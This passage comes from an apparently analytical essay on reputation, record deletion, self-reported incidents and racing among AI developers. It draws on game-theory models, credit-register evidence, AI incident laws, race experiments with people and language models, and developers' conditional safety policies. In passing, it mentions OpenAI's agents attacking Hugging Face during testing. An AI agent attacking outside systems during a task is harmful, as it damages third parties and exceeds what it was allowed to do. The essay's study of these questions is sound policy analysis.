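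The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the models do. Removing a mark is harmful when the offender can pressure the injured party who gave it, but it can be harmless or even useful when the injured party decides freely. None of the models gives the injured party that choice. Removal is random in Li and Lukyanov's model and up to the offender in Pei's models.

### Starting again under a new name

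A company that cannot clear a breach from its record may be able to escape that record by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem on the internet, where a new identity can be very easy to get. Established players can deter cheats by treating newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues". A waiting period can have the same effect in markets where partners are easy to replace.

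*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, describes a version with b at 2 and ℓ at 1 in which a fixed share of players leaves each round and new ones replace them. Suppose this share is 10% and players are newcomers for one round. Newcomers cooperate with everyone, while established players cooperate with each other but defect against newcomers. A newcomer expects a payoff of −0.8 in its first round, and an established player expects 1.1 each round.

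A player that cheats an established partner gains 1 immediately but must then return as a newcomer, and so loses 1.9 in the next round if it is still in the game. It has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so the expected loss is 1.71, which outweighs the gain. But the average payoff across the population is 0.91, instead of the 1 that everyone would get if they all cooperated. Genuine newcomers bear this loss although they have done nothing wrong.

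Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than this waiting period in a large population where players have limited lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. The waiting period is easier to maintain in their game than in the long partnerships that Ghosh and Ray study, where each new pair would rather skip it. Partners in Friedman and Resnick's game meet only once, so an established player gains by exploiting a newcomer and has no reason to waive the waiting period.

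A company that changes its name also loses the good parts of its record. For a company with a long history of good conduct, this makes renaming less attractive than deleting individual breaches. A well-known AI developer would also find it hard to pass as a new company. Renaming is a greater threat where new entrants are common and hard to trace.

Making new identities expensive would reduce the problem. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* finds, in an evolutionary model, that tit-for-tat is stable against players who keep changing their names only if a new identity costs enough. Players who cooperate only with those in good standing can still defeat the name-changers, but only if they rarely cooperate with strangers, which leaves the whole population worse off.

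## The case for letting old breaches lapse

In Li and Lukyanov's model, clearing a record can only do harm, because no mark is ever mistaken and no marked player ever reforms. Real records contain mistakes, and companies change their managers, staff and methods. Holding every breach against a company forever therefore does harm too, although avoiding that harm doesn't always require deleting records.

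### Mistaken marks add up

Suppose 5% of blameless players get a mark by mistake each period. If marks never lapse, about 60% of blameless players are still clear after ten periods and 36% after twenty. By then most of them have a mark, so a mark is poor evidence of dishonesty. If each mark lapses after three periods instead, 86% of blameless players are clear, however long they have been playing.

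Letting breaches lapse early weakens deterrence, and a lending model lets us compare that drawback with the benefit of lapsing. In *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018), lenders meet a new borrower each period. A loan is worth 1 to each side on average if the borrower means to repay, and a borrower who defaults on purpose gets b. Some borrowers who mean to repay can't, and lenders cannot tell bad luck from cheating. After any default, lenders refuse the borrower for a set number of periods. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where borrowers who mean to repay fail to do so on 5% of loans, and borrowers value the next period at 90% of this one.

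| Exclusion after a default | Largest temptation b it deters | Borrowers in good standing in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.8 | 95% |
| 3 periods | 3.1 | 87% |
| 10 periods | 5.3 | 67% |
| For ever | 6.9 | 0% |

Permanent exclusion deters the most, but bad luck eventually shuts out every borrower. The best length of exclusion is the shortest that still deters, which is three periods when b is 3.

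This argument supports forgiving old defaults, which doesn't require deleting them. Bhaskar and Thomas show that lenders with complete records can keep to a three-period exclusion by counting the periods themselves. Deletion helps here only if people would otherwise punish a company for too long.

Deleting records of good conduct along with bad can also make cooperation harder to sustain. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity (2025)* studies players who decide whether to help someone based on that person's reputation. If reputations sometimes become unavailable, cooperation lasts only when help brings a larger benefit relative to what the helper gives up. The conditions for cooperation do not change if observers miss some acts and leave the old reputation in place. A rule that removed only records of old breaches would do less harm than the loss of reputations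 does in this model, since it would leave good reputations alone.

### A marked player may stop trying

A company with a breach permanently on its record has little reason to behave well if others will shun it anyway. Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, shows how this can leave one of two otherwise identical firms with a good reputation and the other with a bad one for a very long time.

In his model, a firm decides each period whether to make an effort, and a new customer decides whether to buy without seeing that decision. Suppose effort costs the firm 0.6, a sale brings it 1, and it values the next period at 90% of this one. After a sale, everyone learns whether the firm made the effort. If nobody buys, the chance that anyone finds out is only 10%.

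A firm with a good reputation earns 0.4 a period by making the effort. Keeping that income from the next period onwards is worth 3.6 today, more than the 0.6 it could save by cheating once. A firm with a bad reputation would have to spend the same 0.6 for a 10% chance of the same 3.6. That chance is worth 0.36, less than the effort costs, so the firm makes no effort and customers are right to avoid it.

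Levine's model also includes a few firms that always make the effort and a few that never do, and a firm occasionally changes from one kind to another. If such changes are rare enough and customers cannot agree on a date for a fresh start, the trap is the only equilibrium with these numbers. An ordinary firm's conduct then depends on whether the last unusual firm in its place always made the effort or never did, which may have been many generations ago.

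Deleting the bad mark might not bring customers back to the firm. In the model, customers who find no recent information about a firm infer that earlier customers had a reason to avoid it, so they avoid it too. Deletion would help only if customers could not tell the resulting record from a good one.

Making good conduct easier to see works better in this case. If outsiders have more than a one-in-six chance of noticing a distrusted firm's effort, the effort is worthwhile for the firm and the trap disappears. A credible outside audit could therefore help a company with a bad record more than deleting a breach would.

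### When quality changes by itself

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, make a case for deleting records. In their model, keeping complete records can end all trade, while deleting bad records late and good ones early can keep it going.

Each seller's products are either good or bad, and this changes at random over time. Suppose a good product is worth 2 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. A seller gets a chance to sell about once a year. About once every ten years, the seller's quality is redrawn at random, with a 40% probability of being good. The average product is worth 0.8, so buyers who know nothing about a seller will not pay enough to cover its costs. After each sale, the buyer reports truthfully whether the product was good.

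If all reports stay public, a seller with a bad report can never recover. Buyers' estimate of the chance that the seller has improved rises towards 40% over the years but never passes it, so nobody buys and the seller never gets a new report. Every good seller eventually turns bad, makes one more sale and is excluded too, until nobody is left trading.

Suppose that bad reports lapse after a set time and good reports are never published. Buyers cannot tell a seller whose bad report has lapsed from one that never had one. They will buy from this unmarked group if at least half of its products are good. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas give the following long-run results.

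| How long bad reports last | Sellers able to trade | Products sold that are good | Yearly gain per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | none sold | 0 |
| 3 years | 53% | 71% | 0.22 |
| 7 years | 42% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 15 years | 31% | 85% | 0.22 |
| For ever | 0% | none sold | 0 |

In this example, bad reports have to last at least six months. If they lapse sooner, the unmarked group contains too many bad sellers for anyone to buy from it. The gain from trade is greatest when the reports last about seven years.

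Deleting old bad reports helps because each sale gives later buyers information about the seller. A seller whose bad report is seven years old is only 20% likely to be good, so no buyer who could see the report would risk buying from it. Once the report lapses, buyers can't distinguish the seller from those with no bad report, so it can trade again. It keeps trading if it has improved, and otherwise its next bad report removes it again.

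Good reports do the opposite by taking good sellers out of the unmarked group, which makes the remaining sellers harder to trust. If bad reports last seven years in this example, good ones must lapse within about 20 months, or buyers will stop dealing with unmarked sellers and the market will shrink. A good seller also renews its good report with every sale, so it can stay out of the unmarked group much longer than any single report lasts.

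Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that a right to have old information removed on request, as in European privacy law, won't produce this pattern, because people will ask to remove only their bad records.

Sellers in the basic model cannot choose their quality, so a bad report deters nobody and deleting it loses no deterrence. In Li and Lukyanov's model, lost deterrence is the main drawback of clearing marks. The two results are compatible because each model leaves out the effect that produces the other's result.

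Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also let sellers work to improve their chance of having good quality the next time their quality changes. Their conclusion still holds if this effort is not too burdensome, although fewer deletion policies work. Even in that version, a seller with a good product cannot cheat its current customer. The argument therefore applies better to failures caused by poor skills or bad management than to a company that breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so.

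It also depends on the average product being worth no more than its cost. If the product were worth more, trade would continue even with complete records, and some forgetting would only increase the gain from trade.

### Why the date of a breach can matter

If records of breaches lapse, how detailed they are before then can determine whether punishment works. Bhaskar and Thomas find that an exact record of the last few periods can stop punishment from working, while a vaguer record can make it work again.

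Suppose b is 3, lenders must refuse a defaulter for three periods, and they see exactly what a borrower did in each of the last three periods but nothing earlier. A borrower who defaulted three periods ago will have a clean record next period if she repays now, just like one who has never defaulted. She therefore has the same reason to repay, so a lender gains by lending to her, and the exclusion lasts only two periods.

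A borrower who defaulted two periods ago is now one period from getting loans again. The same reasoning makes her safe to lend to, and then makes the most recent defaulter safe too. Lenders will lend to both, because each lender cares only about its own loan and no later borrower will punish it for being lenient. No exclusion of any length holds, so borrowers have no reason to repay and lenders stop lending. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that this absence of lending is the only equilibrium that survives small private differences in the players' payoffs.

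Now suppose that lenders see only whether a borrower has defaulted at any time in the last three periods. Borrowers with a bad record are then equally likely to have one, two or three periods of exclusion left. Those with one period left would repay a loan. The others would default, because a new default would lengthen their exclusion only a little. A lender who lends to a borrower with a bad record therefore has a one-third chance of gaining 1 and a two-thirds chance of losing ℓ. If ℓ is 0.8, the lender expects to lose 0.2, so lenders refuse and borrowers with a bad record stay excluded.

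If ℓ is below 0.5, lenders would want to lend to these borrowers, and there is an equilibrium in which they sometimes do. The borrowers with the most time left in their exclusion default again and start a new term of exclusion, so their share of the group grows until lending to the group is no longer attractive.

Bhaskar and Thomas take the limit on memory as given, so their result concerns what to display when a law or a platform requires old entries to disappear. It does not show that a short record is better than a complete one, because complete records would support the same three-period exclusion. The result also holds only if lenders cannot find out the date in another way, and that condition is hard to meet when newspapers have covered the breach.

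### Ratings, and firms that rebuild in order to cheat

Complete records can also erode a good reputation, because customers who see imperfect signals of a firm's effort eventually learn its type. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, proposes a remedy in which a central body sees every signal but hides the past signals from customers and publishes only a rating from a limited set. If there is some initial chance that the firm is the right commitment type, a suitable rating system can sustain its reputation permanently. After any history, the firm can then expect almost the same payoff as if it could publicly commit to its best course of action.

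Ekmekci finds that without commitment types, hiding information in this way cannot improve on what the players could already achieve. The main result also concerns the firm's earnings. Other rating systems in the paper make almost all buyers better off at the firm's expense, so choosing a system partly means choosing whether to favour the firm or the buyers.

Records can also distort conduct. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* builds on a model in which an expert with an unlimited record chooses one action too often because it looks good. For example, an honest mechanic might avoid recommending a new engine because dishonest mechanics recommend one so often. This hurts customers and may cause the market to break down. Simple ratings that cover only a limited period do better than a full record or none.

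However, if a record covers only recent conduct, a strategic firm can cheat, rebuild its record and cheat again. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a market in which new customers see only the last few periods of a firm's behaviour. A firm that has cheated can behave well until the breach drops out of view. Customers who still see the breach know that the firm is strategic, yet they trust it more and more because they expect it to keep rebuilding its record. They gain from what Liu and Skrzypacz call a "reputation bubble", at the expense of later customers who see only the clean record. The profit from cheating grows with trust and sales, and eventually the firm cheats again. Bhaskar and Thomas describe this cycle as building up a reputation before "milking" it.

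A longer record slows each cycle, but it is not always better. *Market Screening with Limited Records* (Kaya and Roy, 2020) models a market in which buyers have to test a seller again when its earlier trades drop out of the record. Longer records reduce this repeated testing, but they also make it more attractive for a low-quality seller to imitate a high-quality one, which limits what buyers can learn. The total gain from trade therefore does not always rise as the record gets longer.

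### What happened when credit registers deleted defaults

Credit registers are a large-scale test of these ideas, because most countries limit how long lenders can see a default. Bhaskar and Thomas cite a finding that 90% of 113 countries with credit bureaus have such limits. In the United States, bureaus must remove the record of a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on the type of bankruptcy.

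Chile carried out a much larger deletion in 2012, when it forced credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people who owed relatively small amounts. Zimmerman and colleagues report in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* that these people made up about 67% of all borrowers in default. The researchers had data on all bank borrowers in the country and access to the deleted records, so they could estimate how the deletion changed each person's apparent risk.

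Deleting records of past defaults made the people who had defaulted look less risky. Some people who had never defaulted, especially poorer people with short borrowing histories, looked riskier because they now resembled those who had. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, found that borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who looked less risky and fell by 6.4% among those who looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5% because the second group accounted for much more of it.

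Less lending may not be a loss, because some loans should not be made. So Liberman and colleagues put their estimates into a model of the credit market. They found that the deletion reduced the total benefit to borrowers and lenders under several assumptions about how lenders set prices. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman concludes that policies that restrict information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

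In 2017, US credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from consumers' reports, which also shifted credit between groups. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that, a year later, people who had such a record removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where such records had been common.

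These results count against deletion, and they confirm that some of the harm falls on innocent people when lenders can no longer tell them from defaulters. They are a weaker test of Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's argument, because Chile selected defaults by size, whereas Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo recommend deleting bad records only when they are old. The benefit in their model also comes from testing sellers again over many years in a market that would otherwise close, whereas Chile's credit market was working before the deletion.

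The estimates also do not measure deterrence. The Chilean deletion covered defaults that had already happened, so its immediate effect on lending does not show whether people would repay less often if they expected another deletion.

### Whether companies report their own incidents

We have assumed so far that a breach enters the record whether or not the offender wants it to. But many AI incidents happen inside a company, and outsiders may never learn of them unless the company reports them. A permanent public mark can discourage companies from reporting, which makes the record less complete.

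Suppose a company loses 100 units when it receives a public mark for an incident. If it hides the incident, outsiders find out 20% of the time, and it then loses 200, which is 100 from the mark and 100 for the concealment. It loses 40 on average by hiding and 100 by reporting, so it hides. If the mark for a self-reported incident lapses early and the company loses only 30, it reports. Outsiders then learn of every incident instead of one in five. But the company's expected loss from an incident falls from 40 to 30, so it has somewhat less reason to prevent one.

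The early lapse has to apply only to breaches the company reports. If the company lost 30 for every mark, it would lose only 26 on average by hiding a breach, so it would still hide it.

Aviation has a well-established version of this bargain. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards, including their own. NASA removes the names before it passes on or publishes what it learns. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation.

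Under AI laws, by contrast, the regulator learns which company had the incident, but the public generally does not see the report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

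New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Public databases do not need a company's consent. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, collects news reports and other submissions about harm involving AI, and usually names the companies involved.

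| System | Who sees a report | Whether it can be removed |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA sees the name; the public can read selected reports without it | NASA removes the name but keeps the account |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other parts of government | The law sets no expiry date |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The law sets no expiry date |
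| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, under confidentiality rules | Authorities must delete data they no longer need |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Editors can change an entry, but the news stories remain |

A confidential report cannot stigmatize a company, because the company's next partner never sees it. The three AI laws therefore make reporting less damaging to a company, but they leave deterrence mostly to the regulator. A company's reputation depends less on how long the regulator keeps the report than on whether anyone else can read it.

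Aviation's solution would be hard to copy. There are many thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually protects the person who reported. But only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so a useful description of an incident might be enough to identify the one responsible. Confidentiality matters most for incidents that nobody outside the company would otherwise discover. It offers the company little when the incident is already public, as with the attack on Hugging Face.

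## Whether AI developers behave like the players in these models

Most of the models so far describe large groups of strangers who interact briefly. AI developers are few, know one another and expect to compete for years. Only some of the results apply to them, and which ones do affects whether one developer's restraint is likely to make its rivals hold back or race ahead.

### A few known rivals

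Unlike the players in Li and Lukyanov's model, AI developers have no fixed last meeting. The grim strategy could therefore sustain cooperation among patient developers even if none of them were honest. Permanent defection would also remain possible, so there would still be tipping points, and honest firms can still make the cooperative outcome easier to reach.

Findings that depend on replaceable partners or very large populations, such as those of Rob and Yang and of Heller and Mohlin, don't apply to AI developers. The argument of Kreps and colleagues fits better because it concerns two players who keep meeting, but it assumes that both know when their meetings will end.

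When there are only a few firms, one firm's character can decide the outcome. Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord has five rivals among the signers, so the share of those rivals that are honest can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. In Li and Lukyanov's model with b = 3, no strategic young players cooperate when the share is 40%, and all of them cooperate when it is 80%. At 60%, both outcomes are stable. Replacing two strategic rivals with honest ones could therefore raise the share from 40% to 80% and move the strategic young players from no cooperation to full cooperation.

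### Who can punish a developer

News of a breach by an AI developer can reach every rival, customer, employee and regulator at once, so it may hurt the company much more than a stigma that only one partner sees. Newspaper coverage also makes a breach hard to erase, so Pei's results apply mainly to events that stay inside a company.

However, AI developers cannot easily punish one rival without affecting the others. In the models, a player can defect against one partner and cooperate with the next. A developer that speeds up to punish one rival also gains an advantage over the rivals that kept their word, and may increase the danger to everyone. Li and Lukyanov's honest type could not follow its rule in a race against one marked company and four clear ones. It would need a narrower sanction, such as refusing to share security research with the marked company.

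Customers, employees and governments can single out one company. A company's relationship with its customers is the closest match to Mailath's example of a patient firm with many buyers, where the classical result is strongest. But customers respond to what affects them, and much of the danger from advanced AI would fall on other people. Employees may care more about that danger, as Amodei's story about new recruits suggests. Governments can impose penalties even when no rival is willing to retaliate.

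The payoff table also leaves out a danger that threatens both players at once. A company that fears such a disaster has a selfish reason to slow down and to want its rival to do the same.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop at any speed from a pause to full speed, which is called racing. Safety, which includes technical research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means developing exactly as fast as safety improves.

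A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's rises. A firm that paces alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both pace, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. These two amounts are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety improving at half of full speed (g = 0.5), they are 1 and 0.5. The hazard in the table is the rate at which disasters occur once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety.

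| Hazard | Equilibrium patterns for two firms that start level at the safety limit |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing; permanent racing is not an equilibrium |

If the hazard rises as the leader's capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. These results cover strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety.

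When the hazard is below 0.5, each firm does better if both race than if both pace. A firm that races gets at least that much whatever its rival does, because a slower rival only raises its profit, so nothing the rival does can make permanent pacing attractive. When the hazard is above 1, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and one firm is at the safety limit, slightly ahead of the other. If the leader keeps racing, its total payoff is 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. Suppose it instead slows to the pace of safety while its rival catches up at full speed. It gets 0.370 if the rival then paces too, and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader resumes. The possible gain is about five times the possible loss,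 so a leader unsure of its rival would do better on average to slow down if it thought the chance of the rival joining in was above 17%. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't face this uncertainty, because each knows the other's strategy.

In the pacing pattern, the firm behind always races until it catches up with the leader. Its racing adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the leader, and a wider gap would make the leader less willing to wait. So a developer that speeds up while the leader holds back may not be defecting. The evidence of its intentions is what it does after it catches up. This conclusion assumes that the follower is harmless, but a careless company in second place could cause a disaster of its own.

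A leader that is already too far ahead of safety will not wait, because it would lose too much growth and still be exposed to disaster while safety caught up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety improved at three quarters of full speed in this example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing.

The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if any firm departs from it. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is too low to make a firm slow down on its own, this threat works if and only if joint pacing is worth more than joint racing. For the profits in this example, that condition gives the same lower cutoff as before.

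### Capabilities that rivals can't see

If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the new model, after a fixed lag, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the lag can be up to 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and up to 0.61 when it is 0.9. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any lag. A firm can therefore gain by showing its unreleased models to an outside evaluator, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding one, such as the research group METR, inside the company.

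In this version, a model earns profits and creates danger only after deployment. Real companies can also create danger with models they have not released, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The version also assumes that everyone knows the firms began by pacing together, which real developers would first have to establish.

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has two strategic firms and no commitment types. It shows that fear of a shared disaster can sustain restraint without honest firms, but not what happens when their number rises.

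### A rival that might never stop

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has a commitment type, but that type always races. Each of two firms can permanently stop developing. A rational firm would like to stop if its rival did, but it thinks the rival may be the type that never stops, and if the rival does stop, the firm learns of it only after a random delay. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. The paper's formulas give the following thresholds in an example where racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average.

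| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Trust below which rational firms never stop | Trust above which they usually do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 7% | 30% |
| 2 units | 9% | 17% |
| 1.25 units | 11% | 13% |

Between the two thresholds, stopping together immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Above the upper threshold, the chance that two rational firms race forever is bounded, and the bound falls as trust rises. With a delay of 2 units and trust at 50%, the chance is at most 4%.

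Faster news makes stopping first less risky, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also tempts a firm to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. When trust is about 8%, two rational firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race in every equilibrium, and if it takes less, stopping becomes likely again. Transparency has no such drawback in the later paper, perhaps because a firm there can resume development if its rival cheats, so it risks less by stopping first.

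In *Racing to Ruin*, the committed firms are committed to racing, so having more of them reduces cooperation. This is an extreme version of the problem with unconditional cooperators, because in both cases the rival's response can't change what the committed firm does.

### Experiments with an AI race

People's behaviour in a simplified race gives some evidence on how restraint spreads. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online participants to play rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The leader at the end won 100 points, shared if players tied, but a winner could suffer a setback and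 lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

One Unsafe move was enough to beat a player who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player can expect 103 points and the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27. The group with a maximum risk of 10% did not face this dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each at that risk.

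The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players whose maximum risk was 90% did not choose Unsafe less often than those whose maximum was 60%, and a test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

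The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of a player's lead lowered its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

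Exploratory results like these are useful for choosing what to test next. Researchers who try several explanations after their predictions fail are likely to find some that fit by chance, so the borderline result on falling behind needs a new experiment. The copying effect is more credible because it appeared in every version of the analysis and resembles what people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of a single Unsafe move.

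The experiment also leaves out much that matters for reputation. Players had no record from earlier races, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The results suggest that restraint and recklessness can both spread between two rivals, but we can't infer from them how a company with a board, investors and a public safety policy would respond.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the race with AI models as the players. They first repeated the main regression on the human data and got almost the same estimates. This confirms the calculation but adds no evidence about people.

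In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven AI models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but the opponent's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people did next, barely helped predict what the model did. People also differed from one another much more than most of the models differed between runs.

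These figures may not reflect strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the prompt from the most cautious description of the company's executive to the most risk-seeking also raised the players' rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI agent's behaviour in such a race may therefore depend mostly on what its operator tells it, and the experiment provides little evidence of how AI developers themselves behave.

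### Anthropic's policy change

Direct evidence about the developers has to come from what they promise and do. Anthropic used to present its safety policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now lists security strong enough to resist theft by governments' hackers among its recommendations for the industry.

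Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, they would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model here is one that could bring about in one year the AI progress that would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

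| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed to do so |
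| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the case that worries people most. The second promise is also fragile because it depends on every relevant competitor meeting the standard. If there were five of them and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting it, all five would do so only 33% of the time. In July 2026, Anthropic partly filled the gap by adding to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, though this is a statement of intent and not a promise.

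The first promise resembles the leader's behaviour in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but it ends sooner. The leader in that model waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then pace together. Anthropic's promise to wait lapses once the company loses its lead. The second promise would then have to take over, but it applies only if the competitors that have caught up can show that their models are safe.

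### Where a conditional promise starts

Anthropic's old and new policies both depended on what competitors did. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if they do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The first move matters a great deal if rivals copy each other. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating will cooperate forever, but two who copy each other after starting with defection will defect forever, even though each would have cooperated if the other had done so first. Fernández Domingos and Han include both rules in a model of their race, and the rule that starts with Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 60%. Anthropic's new policy is milder than that rule, since it keeps existing protections. But if every developer adopted the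 same policy, each could wait for the others to adopt the expensive safeguards first.

Other developers have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than that developer. If two companies followed the last condition, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could drop below the other. Google DeepMind was less specific in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

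The companies' leaders describe their position in the same way. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In September, Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. By then, signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* had risen from 1,171 to 1,386. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

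This support is weak evidence of which firms would keep an agreement. Between the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a purely selfish firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing, so it would have no reason to oppose joint pacing in public. A firm's willingness to open its unreleased models to inspection would be better evidence, because a firm that planned to race in secret would have more to lose from inspection.

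### Honest, strategic or neither

A firm that promises to restrain itself only if others do could be either honest or strategic in Li and Lukyanov's sense, and the wording of its promise can't show which. Their honest players also follow a conditional rule, but they keep to it even when doing so is against their interests. A strategic firm might adopt the same rule because it expects its rivals to respond, and might abandon it once they stopped responding.

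A company might care about harm to the public as well as its own profits. It would still weigh the consequences of each choice, so in these models it would be a strategic type with different payoffs. Anthropic's argument for the new policy is of this kind, because it depends on whether pausing alone would make the world safer. Such a company might hold back where a purely commercial one would not, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if firms count losses to society. But rivals would find such a company harder to predict than one with a fixed rule, because they would have to know how it judged the risks.

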